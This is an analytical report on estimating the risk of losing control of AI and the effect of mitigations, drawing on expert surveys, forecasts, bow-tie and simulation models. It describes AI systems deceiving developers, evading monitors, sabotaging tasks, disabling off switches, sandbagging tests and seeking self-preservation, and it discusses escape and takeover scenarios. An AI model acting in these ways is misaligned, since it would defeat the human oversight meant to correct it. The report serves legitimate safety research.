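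Stix and her co-authors expect the limits to weaken over time. As AI becomes more useful, companies and armies will want to give it more access, and more capable systems may persuade people to grant it or find ways to get it themselves. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable system has enough access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control, but they don't give a probability or estimate how much their limits would help.

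### Emergency response

When prevention fails, governments and companies may still be able to contain an incident. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and track large concentrations of computing power. Companies should rehearse their procedures and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. Ordinary cybersecurity is essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

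Emergency response is most useful for bounded loss of control. Hugging Face's detection of the OpenAI agents in July 2026 shows that defenders can stop some systems today, but it is weak evidence that they could stop much more capable ones. Emergency response is poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, which may never involve a single incident that would trigger it. The summary of the RAND work gives no figure for how many catastrophes better preparation would prevent.

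### Fallback measures when alignment has failed

Some measures assume that a misaligned system already exists. Plan A includes being ready to trade with AI systems that escape or nearly escape, instead of treating them purely as enemies. A misaligned system might accept a modest but safe share of what it wants rather than risk trying to take everything. Suppose a takeover would be worth 100 to the system, failure would be worth nothing, and people offer a deal worth 20. If the system thinks people are 80% likely to keep their word, the deal has an expected value of 16. The system should accept if its chance of taking over is 10% and refuse if it is 50%.

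Such agreements could therefore work with early systems of limited power, if the systems trust the offer and people can trust the systems. They would not work with a system that is nearly certain to win. They might also move some of the risk into the gradual branch, since misaligned systems that earn wages could eventually own most of the world's resources without breaking any agreement. There is no published estimate of the effect.

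As another fallback, the 2023 talk suggested using trustworthy AI systems to strengthen computer security everywhere before untrustworthy ones appear. Trustworthy systems could also take the online jobs that a rogue system might do to earn money for computing power.

### Early deception or later failure

Researchers also disagree about when the danger will be greatest. Some worry most about the first systems able to do advanced research, which might deceive their developers and seize an early opportunity to take control. Others think people can probably contain those systems, and expect disaster later, when developers build a far more capable system by relying on safety research that looked convincing but was wrong. The earlier systems could have produced that research without intending harm, by making mistakes that nobody could spot.

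Limits on access, emergency response and agreements with AI systems help most in the first case. In the second, the priorities are better ways to check research and enough time to use them, which favours a slowdown. Plan A needs both sets of measures because it relies on expert-level systems to solve alignment for their successors, and those systems may not be fully aligned themselves.

Suppose two researchers put the total risk at 24%. One thinks early systems have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and later systems have a 5% chance if humanity survives the early ones. The other reverses the two figures. A measure that halves the early risk lowers the total by 9.5 percentage points for the first researcher but by only 2 for the second. The second researcher's early risk falls by just 2.5 points, and in a fifth of the cases where the measure prevents an early catastrophe, a later one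 happens anyway. The results are reversed for a measure that halves the later risk.

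## Expert estimates of risk with and without mitigation

Most published guesses about what safety measures would achieve come from one or two people. But in late 2025, the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 272 experts on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how likely these experts thought various AI catastrophes were, with and without extra precautions.

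### How the Delphi study worked

Experts in a Delphi study see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstandings while limiting the pressure to agree with famous colleagues. This study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

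The study covered 24 risks from the AI risk repository, the database of classifications mentioned earlier. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number qualified to rate each one ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for misalignment.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five grades of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Harm was catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Some outcomes not measured in deaths or money also counted, such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because cybercrime already costs more than that each year. The grade below still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss had no grade.

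This threshold is much lower than most of those in earlier sections. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, and Carlsmith's fourth premise required $1 trillion of damage. The kinds of catastrophic harm may also not be equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. An expert worried about an expensive software failure and one worried about a takeover could therefore both have put their points in the top grade.

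The experts estimated the risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

### The falls in the probability of catastrophe

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The figures below are averages across the experts who rated each risk.

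| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |

For misalignment, the study reports a fall of 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies a starting value of about 17%. Because both reported figures are rounded, the relative reduction could be from 44% to 50%.

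The experts seem to think that reasonable efforts would prevent a little under half of the catastrophes from misaligned AI. But the 8-point reduction assumes that people make those efforts, and it is measured against something close to the no-further-action baseline described earlier. If there is a 40% chance that people make them in the futures that would otherwise end in catastrophe, the expected reduction is 3.2 points.

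The study gives some reason to doubt that the efforts will happen. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to AI developers and governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the whole cost of a benefit that everyone shares.

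### A package that nobody defined

Saeri and colleagues deliberately described pragmatic mitigations in a single sentence. They worried that a more specific description, such as a percentage of economic output, would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They also didn't want to impose policy assumptions that experts might reasonably reject. In a pilot test, six people understood "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic measures for the near term.

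The experts' written comments suggest that they imagined quite different packages of measures. One expected much of the reduction in misalignment risk to come from "slowing down AI progress", which not everyone would call a pragmatic measure, and from rules that force laboratories to adopt basic internal security. Another, writing about dangerous capabilities, listed controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release and incident reporting. Others thought of research on aligning AI with human values, and some doubted that pragmatic measures would do much about misalignment.

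The 47% is therefore an average over many packages and doesn't correspond to any single policy a government could adopt. It also doesn't show which part of a package would reduce the risk. Suppose half the experts imagined a slowdown that would cut the risk from 17% to 3%, and the other half imagined company testing that would cut it only to 15%. The average would still be 9%, although neither group expected that result.

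Saeri and colleagues don't present the falls in estimated risk as estimates of effectiveness. They say the survey did not cover whether mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is, and suggest a separate Delphi study on those questions.

### Room to fall

Higher risks can fall by more percentage points simply because they start higher. If every expert had halved every probability without considering particular measures, dangerous capabilities would have fallen by almost 11 points, misalignment by 8.5 and a risk that started at 10% by only 5. The largest falls in the study were in risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations: experts find these risks easier to reduce, or work on them has already begun. They can't distinguish between the three explanations with their data.

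Comparing relative reductions removes most of this effect. Four of the five risks in the table fell by 39% to 47%, a narrow range for such different problems. Average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks (0.36 to 0.53 points). Perhaps many experts applied a general reduction for mitigation efforts and adjusted it only slightly for each risk.

The exception is competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Its estimated risk falls by 58% with mitigation, but the estimate without mitigation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. If the mitigated estimate stayed at 7%, the ends of that interval would give relative reductions of 42% and 68%. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty because the same experts gave both estimates, but it is a good reason not to conclude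 that races are the easiest problem to fix.

### Overlapping categories

Loss of control is spread across several of the 24 risks rather than listed as its own. The active form falls mainly under misalignment. Much of the passive form would come under "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI systems. Accidents among many interacting agents are a separate category. A scenario can fit more than one category. One expert, for example, expected interactions among agents to be a main way people lose their agency, since society could come to depend on millions of agents that nobody can safely turn off.

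"Dangerous capabilities" is even broader. It includes harm from AI systems that can deceive people, attack computers or copy themselves, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. A misaligned system that used its hacking skills to cause $100 billion of damage would also count under misalignment, and a terrorist attack with a biological weapon made using AI would also count under weapons. The study's supplement says the original classification was designed to have no overlaps, but a footnote in the main text says these two categories "overlap in practice".

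Competitive dynamics overlaps in a different way, because a race is usually a cause of some other failure. If two companies race and one of them releases a misaligned system, an expert on competitive dynamics and an expert on misalignment could both include the resulting catastrophe in their estimates.

The estimates can't be added or turned into shares, because one catastrophe can count towards several risks and more than one can happen within five years. The study's five most severe risks are dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics, centralisation of power and false information, which starts at 12.8%. Their estimates and misalignment's 17% add up to about 107%, and misalignment's share of that total would be meaningless.

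The overall probability of at least one catastrophe is just as hard to work out. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give a probability of 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all the other categories fell within dangerous capabilities, the probability would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability, because they didn't ask about it and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The overall benefit of mitigation is equally unclear. The falls for dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics and misalignment add up to 36 percentage points, but if those four categories described the same catastrophes, the real fall would be less than 10 points.

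### Who answered

The panel was probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Some members had nominated themselves through a public form, and each person rated only the risks in their own field. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Forecasting tournaments with stricter thresholds have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's lower threshold and the choice of respondents probably both contribute to the gap between its estimates and the tournaments', but nobody has measured how much each matters.

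The experts also disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, particularly for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment. An average can hide this disagreement. For example, if one in five experts gave misalignment a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest gave it about 6%, the average would be 17%, even though hardly any of them would have given an estimate close to that.

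Estimates of relative reduction may depend less on who is surveyed, because a pessimist and an optimist can agree that a measure would halve the risk. But the 47% figure applies to catastrophes that cause at least $100 billion in damage or a million deaths by 2030. The measures that prevent those might prevent a smaller fraction of takeovers, because takeovers are more likely to involve systems that hide their intentions.

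### A study that named its safeguards

An earlier study shows how risk estimates change when researchers specify the measures. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that starts in 2028 and kills more than 100,000 people.

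In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the probability at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when participants had to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. They then considered two sets of safeguards. In the first, developers must keep their most advanced models closed, so that outsiders can't download and modify them, and must protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In the second, major economies require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median fell to 0.4%.

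This is a fall of 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%. The safeguards removed about 89% of the 0.95 points that AI had added. These figures depend on the assumed capability and on governments and companies adopting both sets of safeguards.

The 68% is more useful than the Delphi figures because it is for specific measures that a legislator could write into law and a critic could dispute one by one. It isn't directly comparable with the 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, because DNA screening does nothing about cyberattacks or autonomous weapons. It also doesn't apply to loss of control, because the safeguards work by denying people dangerous help or materials, and a misaligned system that already has both might get around them.

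Later evidence showed errors in both directions in the forecasts. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. But a model that scores well on a test doesn't necessarily help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025.

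In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 forecasters and experts gave a median prediction that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning this, the median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If AI adds less danger than experts assumed, there is also less danger for AI safeguards to remove, though newer models may be more helpful than those in the trial.

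Because of random assignment, the two groups should have been alike apart from their access to AI, so a large difference in success would have been due to AI. The same survey also asked for conditional forecasts. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecast of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The trial wouldn't cause any outbreaks, but its result would be evidence that AI had become more dangerous than people had thought.

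### How informative an event is

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used conditional forecasts to look for the events in the next few decades that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all 75 and then spent more time on a smaller selection.

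The team ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer would change a person's forecast on average. This depends on how likely the event is and how far the forecast would move if it happened, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen has a low value. The main score is a percentage of the highest possible value, where 100% would mean that the answer completely settled whether extinction would happen.

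The highest score, 6.3%, went to a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would respond ineffectively. The best of the popular forecasting-website questions used for comparison scored 0.28%. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

One high-scoring question is whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. If this happened, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction would rise about 13-fold, from 0.25% to 3.4%. A separate group of experts, who started at 17%, would roughly double theirs. The samples were tiny, though, and the high score is partly due to one person with a very strong opinion.

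These figures don't mean that a law against freezing people's assets would reduce the risk of extinction 13-fold. Such a freeze would be alarming mainly as a sign that AI systems had a great deal of power and that people had failed to restrain them. A law that prevented only the freeze would leave that underlying danger in place and might deprive people of a useful warning. McCaslin and colleagues say that the links in their trees need not be causal.

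These conditional estimates can produce absurd results if read as causal. Experts would lower their probability of extinction from AI by about a fifth if they learned that extinction-level pathogens had become feasible. A causal reading would imply that such pathogens protect humanity from AI. With only four to six experts per question, the drop may be noise.

A very effective measure can also have a low value of information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule halves the risk from 20% to 10% and is 99% likely to pass. A forecaster who knows this would already put the risk at 10.1%, so news that the rule has passed lowers the forecast by only 0.1 percentage points. One of the popular questions, about restrictions on computing power, scored 0.13%. The score alone doesn't show whether the superforecasters thought restrictions would be ineffective or were just fairly sure whether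 restrictions would happen.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

A conditional forecast of the risk given a treaty is the probability of catastrophe in futures where countries sign one. The treaty's causal effect is how much it changes the risk, holding fixed everything that came before it. The two can differ a lot, because the conditions that lead countries to sign a treaty may also affect the risk.

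Suppose that AI is either very dangerous or fairly safe, and that governments have some idea which. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 30% | 70% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a treaty | 40% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that countries sign | 80% | 10% |

The treaty halves the risk in both worlds. But countries sign in 24% of all futures because the world is dangerous (30% × 80%) and in only 7% where it is safe (70% × 10%). The probability of catastrophe given a treaty is therefore

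(24% × 20% + 7% × 2%) ÷ 31% = 15.9%.

Countries fail to sign in 6% of futures where the world is dangerous and in 63% where it is safe, so the probability of catastrophe without a treaty is

(6% × 40% + 63% × 4%) ÷ 69% = 7.1%.

Of the futures with a treaty, 77% are dangerous, compared with 9% of those without. A forecaster who answered both questions perfectly would therefore give a risk of 16% with a treaty and 7% without one, but it would be wrong to conclude from this difference that the treaty more than doubles the risk.

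To find the causal effect, the analyst has to give each world the same weight in both calculations:

- with a treaty in every future: 30% × 20% + 70% × 2% = 7.4%;
- with no treaty in any future: 30% × 40% + 70% × 4% = 14.8%.

The treaty lowers the risk by 7.4 percentage points, or by half, as it should.

The error can also go the other way, because countries may find it easiest to cooperate in a safe world, where nobody is racing. If the chances of signing are reversed, to 10% in the dangerous world and 80% in the safe one, the risk is 2.9% given a treaty and 27.7% without one. The treaty then appears to remove almost 90% of the risk, although it still removes only half.

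The Delphi study is open to both errors. It asked experts to assume that governments and companies make an effort, without giving a reason for it. An expert who imagined that a frightening accident had forced them to act would give a higher risk estimate than one who imagined unusually sensible leaders. Neither would be estimating the effect of the measures alone.

Williams and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having participants compare futures with and without safeguards while assuming the same AI capability, much as an analyst might compare outcomes with and without a treaty within the dangerous world. The futures could still differ in other ways. For example, governments might require DNA screening only after an attack, or the governments that require it might also be better at stopping epidemics.

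A survey could reduce the ambiguity by asking participants to suppose that a measure takes effect for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as an unexpected election result. It could also ask how likely each kind of world is and what the risk would be there with and without the measure. This takes more questions, but the answers would show whether two experts disagree about the measure itself or about the world in which people would adopt it.

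## Engineering and simulation models of loss of control

The experts in the Delphi study had to judge in their heads how a whole package of precautions would work. Safety engineers instead map how an accident could happen, put a number on each part and combine the numbers with a formula. Several groups have recently tried this for loss of control or adapted other kinds of model to it.

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out |
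|---|---|---|
| Bow-tie diagram | Probabilities of threats and failure rates of safeguards | A probability of loss of control |
| Six-step risk model | Scenarios, historical data, AI test scores and expert estimates | A range for yearly harm, with and without AI |
| Governability model | Rates at which misbehaviour arises, spreads and gets fixed | The share of AI work that resists oversight, over time |
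| Behavioural score | Results of 29 tests of an AI model | A score between 0 and 1 for that model |
| System-theoretic analysis (STPA) | A map of who controls what, and with what feedback | A list of ways control could fail, without probabilities |

### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has the accident, or central event, in the middle. The threats that could cause it are on the left, each with preventive barriers. The possible consequences are on the right, each with barriers that could limit the harm. A June 2026 preprint uses such a diagram to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070.

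The preprint gives each of six threats a starting probability and each barrier a probability of failing when people need it. A threat leads to loss of control only if all its barriers fail, so its contribution is

probability of the threat × failure probability of each barrier in turn.

The threat of disabled off switches, for example, has a probability of 14%. The barriers are hardware failsafes, backup switches and limits on computing power, with failure probabilities of 65%, 60% and 40%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 2.2%. The preprint's central values give the following results for the six threats.

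| Threat | Starting probability | All its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Hidden misalignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Values that nobody can correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Disabled off switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Misuse of aligned AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| **Total (from unrounded values)** | | | **12.4%** |

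To represent uncertainty, the preprint also gives each input a lowest and a highest value. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. The median total was 12.8%, and 90% of the totals were between 11.3% and 14.4%. The median is slightly above 12.4% because several of the ranges extend further up than down.

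### Why the interval is so narrow

An interval of three percentage points is surprisingly narrow for a question on which reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave answers from 0.00002% to more than 77%. One reason is that the input ranges are narrow, with each barrier's failure probability varying by at most 10 percentage points either way. According to the preprint's notes, 12 of the 23 inputs on the left side of the diagram have no direct quotation to support them and were inferred from other statements.

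The interval is also narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high values for some threats largely cancel out low values for others. But someone who is pessimistic about one safeguard is often pessimistic about the rest. If all the inputs were high or low together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 24%, more than five times as wide. The narrow interval therefore mostly reflects the assumption of independence, although the preprint describes it as a sign of robustness.

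The barriers themselves may also fail together, which would change the central estimate as well as the interval. An AI system clever enough to defeat a hardware failsafe could probably defeat the backup switches too. In the extreme case, whenever the strongest barrier against a threat failed, all the others would fail too, and the total would be 38% instead of 12.4%.

Adding the six contributions assumes the threats never overlap, but a single system might hide its goals, gain power and disable its off switch, which would fit three of them. Misuse of aligned AI is also odd to include, since people who misuse a system may still control it. Without that row, the total falls to 10%.

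On the right side of the diagram, the preprint rates six consequences from 7 to 10 for severity and calculates an "expected severity" of 1.85. It presents this as a sign that mitigation would work in most scenarios and describes the score as conditional on loss of control. But the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% probability of losing control, so the score is low mainly because the event is unlikely. The 2023 scenario tree contains the same mistake. Dividing by 12.8% gives a score of about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds consequences that can occur together.

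The preprint also tests which inputs matter most. Setting alignment techniques to the best value in their assumed range lowers the risk from 12.8% to 11.5%, a relative reduction of about 10%. Governance and shutdown mechanisms each change it by 5–6%, and access controls by about 4%. These figures depend on the width of the assumed ranges. If alignment techniques never failed, the risk would fall by almost half, because they are a barrier against three of the six threats. The published 10% is therefore the effect of a modest improvement and is weak evidence of what alignment research could achieve.

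### Six steps from a scenario to a number

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, developed a more careful method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six steps and applies them to cyberattacks that people carry out with the help of AI.

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave up to 560 possibilities, which the team narrowed down using past attacks and plausibility.
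2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from historical records where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. At present these are mostly scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
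5. Ask experts how the quantities would change with a model of a given ability. For instance, how likely is a criminal group to develop a certain kind of malware if its model can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but no harder ones?
6. Combine the answers in a simulation, which gives results such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a certain sum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 0.5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts by each to 30 and the success rate to 1%, the expected damage rises to $72 million a year, and the additional $52 million is the risk from AI.

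Murray and colleagues' simulation treats expert disagreement differently from the bow-tie model. In each run it takes all its values from a single expert, so it never combines an optimist's figure for one step with a pessimist's for the next. This keeps the experts' disagreement in the result and avoids the underestimate that comes from multiplying averages, as in the 2023 scenario tree.

The cyber models still don't link the number of attackers to the chance that an attack succeeds, although more attackers would presumably try if success became more likely. The team also warns that the method probably understates the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommends modelling such events separately.

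### Adapting the six steps to loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control too, but several steps would have to change. The third would largely disappear because, as they acknowledge, loss of control has no baseline from before AI. Criminals attacked computers long before they had AI, but loss of control requires an AI system. An analyst could instead compare a new model with its predecessor, but would still have no long historical record to start from.

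Errors in estimates of loss-of-control risk would also be harder to catch. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by altering three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. An expert on loss of control might well accept an altered figure, because they have seen few real incidents and no catastrophes.

The second step counts human attackers, so modeling loss of control would require other quantities, such as the number of AI systems at work and how often each tries to escape oversight. For the threat of AI systems persuading people to weaken safeguards, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, count how often people face decisions that could undermine control.

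Benchmarks would also be a poorer guide, because they measure what a system can do, while loss of control depends as well on what it tends to do when unobserved. A deceptive system might even score badly on purpose. Finally, the method is not meant for risks that build up through cascading effects over time, so it would leave out gradual disempowerment.

### A race between monitoring and evasion

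In August 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a simulation of how control might change as AI systems do more of the work to build their successors. The simulation divides this work into two competing pools: cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation of AI, and uncooperative work, which makes the next generation harder to oversee and tends to make it uncooperative too.

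Five quantities drive the model:

- leakage, the fraction of cooperative or human work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI (6.2% in the central estimate);
- self-propagation, or how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work (equally well);
- monitoring, which reveals misbehaviour (half of it at present);
- evasion, which hides misbehaviour and grows both through deliberate effort and because AI systems become more complex;
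- the fix rate, or how quickly developers correct the problems they have found (half of them in about four months).

EleutherAI estimates that 5% of AI work is uncooperative at the start. It doubles an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% because it assumes monitors catch only half of misbehaviour. The table below uses the central estimates to show how that 5% can grow, with the existing amount of AI work set to 100 units.

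| | Today: human work is five times AI work | Human work negligible, share still 5% | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uncooperative work from leakage | 36.9 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| New uncooperative work from self-propagation | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Fraction that developers catch and fix | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| Uncooperative work left | 30.2 | 7.8 | 24.0 |
| All new work | 592 | 98 | 96 |
| **Uncooperative share of new work** | **5%** | **8%** | **25%** |

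Today the share of uncooperative work is stable because humans do most of the work and dilute what the uncooperative systems pass on. As humans do a smaller proportion of the work, self-propagation matters more and the share rises. More uncooperative work then leads to more evasion, so developers catch a smaller fraction of it. The share settles at 25%, where new uncooperative work just replaces the old.

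EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. When it varied the uncertain inputs at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures. The central path also stays below 10% if leakage is half the estimate, or if uncooperative work is about 30% worse at reproducing itself.

### Which parameters an intervention would move

Developers can influence monitoring and the fix rate more directly. Roughly tripling investment in monitoring, relative to total investment in AI development, keeps the central path below 10%, as does fixing known problems about six times as fast. But even extremely fast repairs can't bring the share below about 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have found. Cleaning up today's systems has no lasting effect, because the share returns to the same long-run level whatever its starting value.

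The model measures time by the growth of AI work instead of by the calendar, so a slowdown that delayed everything equally would only postpone the same outcome. A slowdown would help only if monitoring and repairs slowed less than AI development. EleutherAI assumes that AI work doubles every five months. If it doubled every 30 months and developers still fixed half of the known problems in four months, the fix rate would be six times as high relative to AI growth. This supports slowdowns that let safety work continue, which is what most advocates propose.

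The amount of misbehaviour that developers observe gives some warning. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today once AI work has caught up with human work, the chance of staying below the 10% line is 60%, compared with 29% if misbehaviour is higher. But every good path in the simulation had a bad counterpart with almost the same observations, so a clean record can't prove that a system is safe.

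The 25% depends heavily on the assumption that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread, the uncooperative share would be about 1.5%. The 2.5% is also quite uncertain. It is based partly on Google DeepMind audits that found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated tasks but in only a fraction of a percent when the tasks were more natural. Much higher leakage, by contrast, would require far more safety work. At 90% leakage, which EleutherAI uses to represent the AI 2027 scenario, the uncooperative share would still be just over 10% even if monitoring and repairs both improved 30-fold.

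The accompanying explainer, EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, suggests using such models for "a first-pass policy impact analysis". They can show which measures are worth comparing, but the uncooperative share is not a probability of catastrophe. To estimate how much extra monitoring reduces the risk of a takeover, an analyst would still have to estimate how likely a takeover is at uncooperative shares of 25% and 10%. The model also assumes that governments and companies never change policy in response to what they see, and that uncooperative systems hide but don't fight back. EleutherAI considers it a poor guide once those systems become powerful.

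### A score for individual AI models

EleutherAI's simulation describes the whole field, whereas Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to measure how close a particular AI model is to the conditions for losing control. They test three factors: misaligned motives, the ability to do serious harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. These cover 13 narrower traits, such as self-preservation, hacking skill and deception, which the team measures with 29 tasks. The score is the product of the three factors:

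score = motive × capability × evasion.

A model with 0.5 on each factor therefore scores 0.125, while one with 0.9 on the first two and 0.1 on evasion scores 0.081. The factors are multiplied on the assumption that a single weak one prevents the harm. The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, so 0.12 doesn't mean a 12% chance of losing control. They also don't cover passive loss of control.

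To check the score, Huang and colleagues built 400 test cases, 20 variations of each of 20 scenarios. A model failed if it completed the harmful goal and another AI model, GPT-4.1, didn't detect this when reviewing the record. Across the 260 combinations of model and scenario, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates (0.57² = 0.32). When each model's results were averaged across scenarios, the correlation was 0.84. Averaging smooths out differences between scenarios, and with only 13 models the 95% confidence interval is wide (roughly 0.54 to 0.95).

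Huang and colleagues validated the score only against their own simulations. They built each scenario by combining one trait from each of the three factors, so the score and the failure rate come from the same theory of how control is lost. A high correlation shows that short tests can predict behaviour in longer tests of the same kind, but not that either would predict a real loss of control. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real events to compare with.

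The study is more useful for measuring how well interventions work, which is rare in this literature. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the cases. Extra training aimed at its worst motives lowered this to 25%, and telling the monitor which forms of evasion to expect lowered it to 30%. Both measures together lowered it to 22%, a 31% reduction in failures, with almost no loss of general ability. If the two worked independently, the combined rate would be 23% (32% × 25/32 × 30/32), so they seem to overlap very little.

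The 31% figure comes from one medium-sized model in artificial tests, against a monitor that was already an old model when the study appeared, so it may not be a reliable estimate of effectiveness for a risk model. A more capable system might learn to behave well in the tests without its motives changing.

### Failures of interaction

All these models multiply or add quantities for separate parts. Critics from safety engineering object that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. Barrett and colleagues recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Safety engineers have used it for decades.

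The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then maps who or what gives instructions, what carries them out, and how feedback returns. Next, the analyst looks for instructions that would be dangerous if given wrongly, too late or not at all, and works out how each failure could happen, for example through a misunderstanding of the situation, a faulty sensor or a delay. Barrett and colleagues add prompts about AI for each part of this loop and try them on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

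Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated monitor and human reviewers each miss 10% of an AI system's dangerous actions in tests. If the reviewers see only what the monitor flags, they can't catch anything it misses. The monitor then misses 10% of the dangerous actions and the reviewers miss a tenth of the other 90%, so 19% get through. Multiplying the two miss rates, as a bow-tie model would, gives only 1%. That estimate is wrong even though both safeguards work as well as they did in testing, because it leaves out how they are connected, which an STPA map would show.

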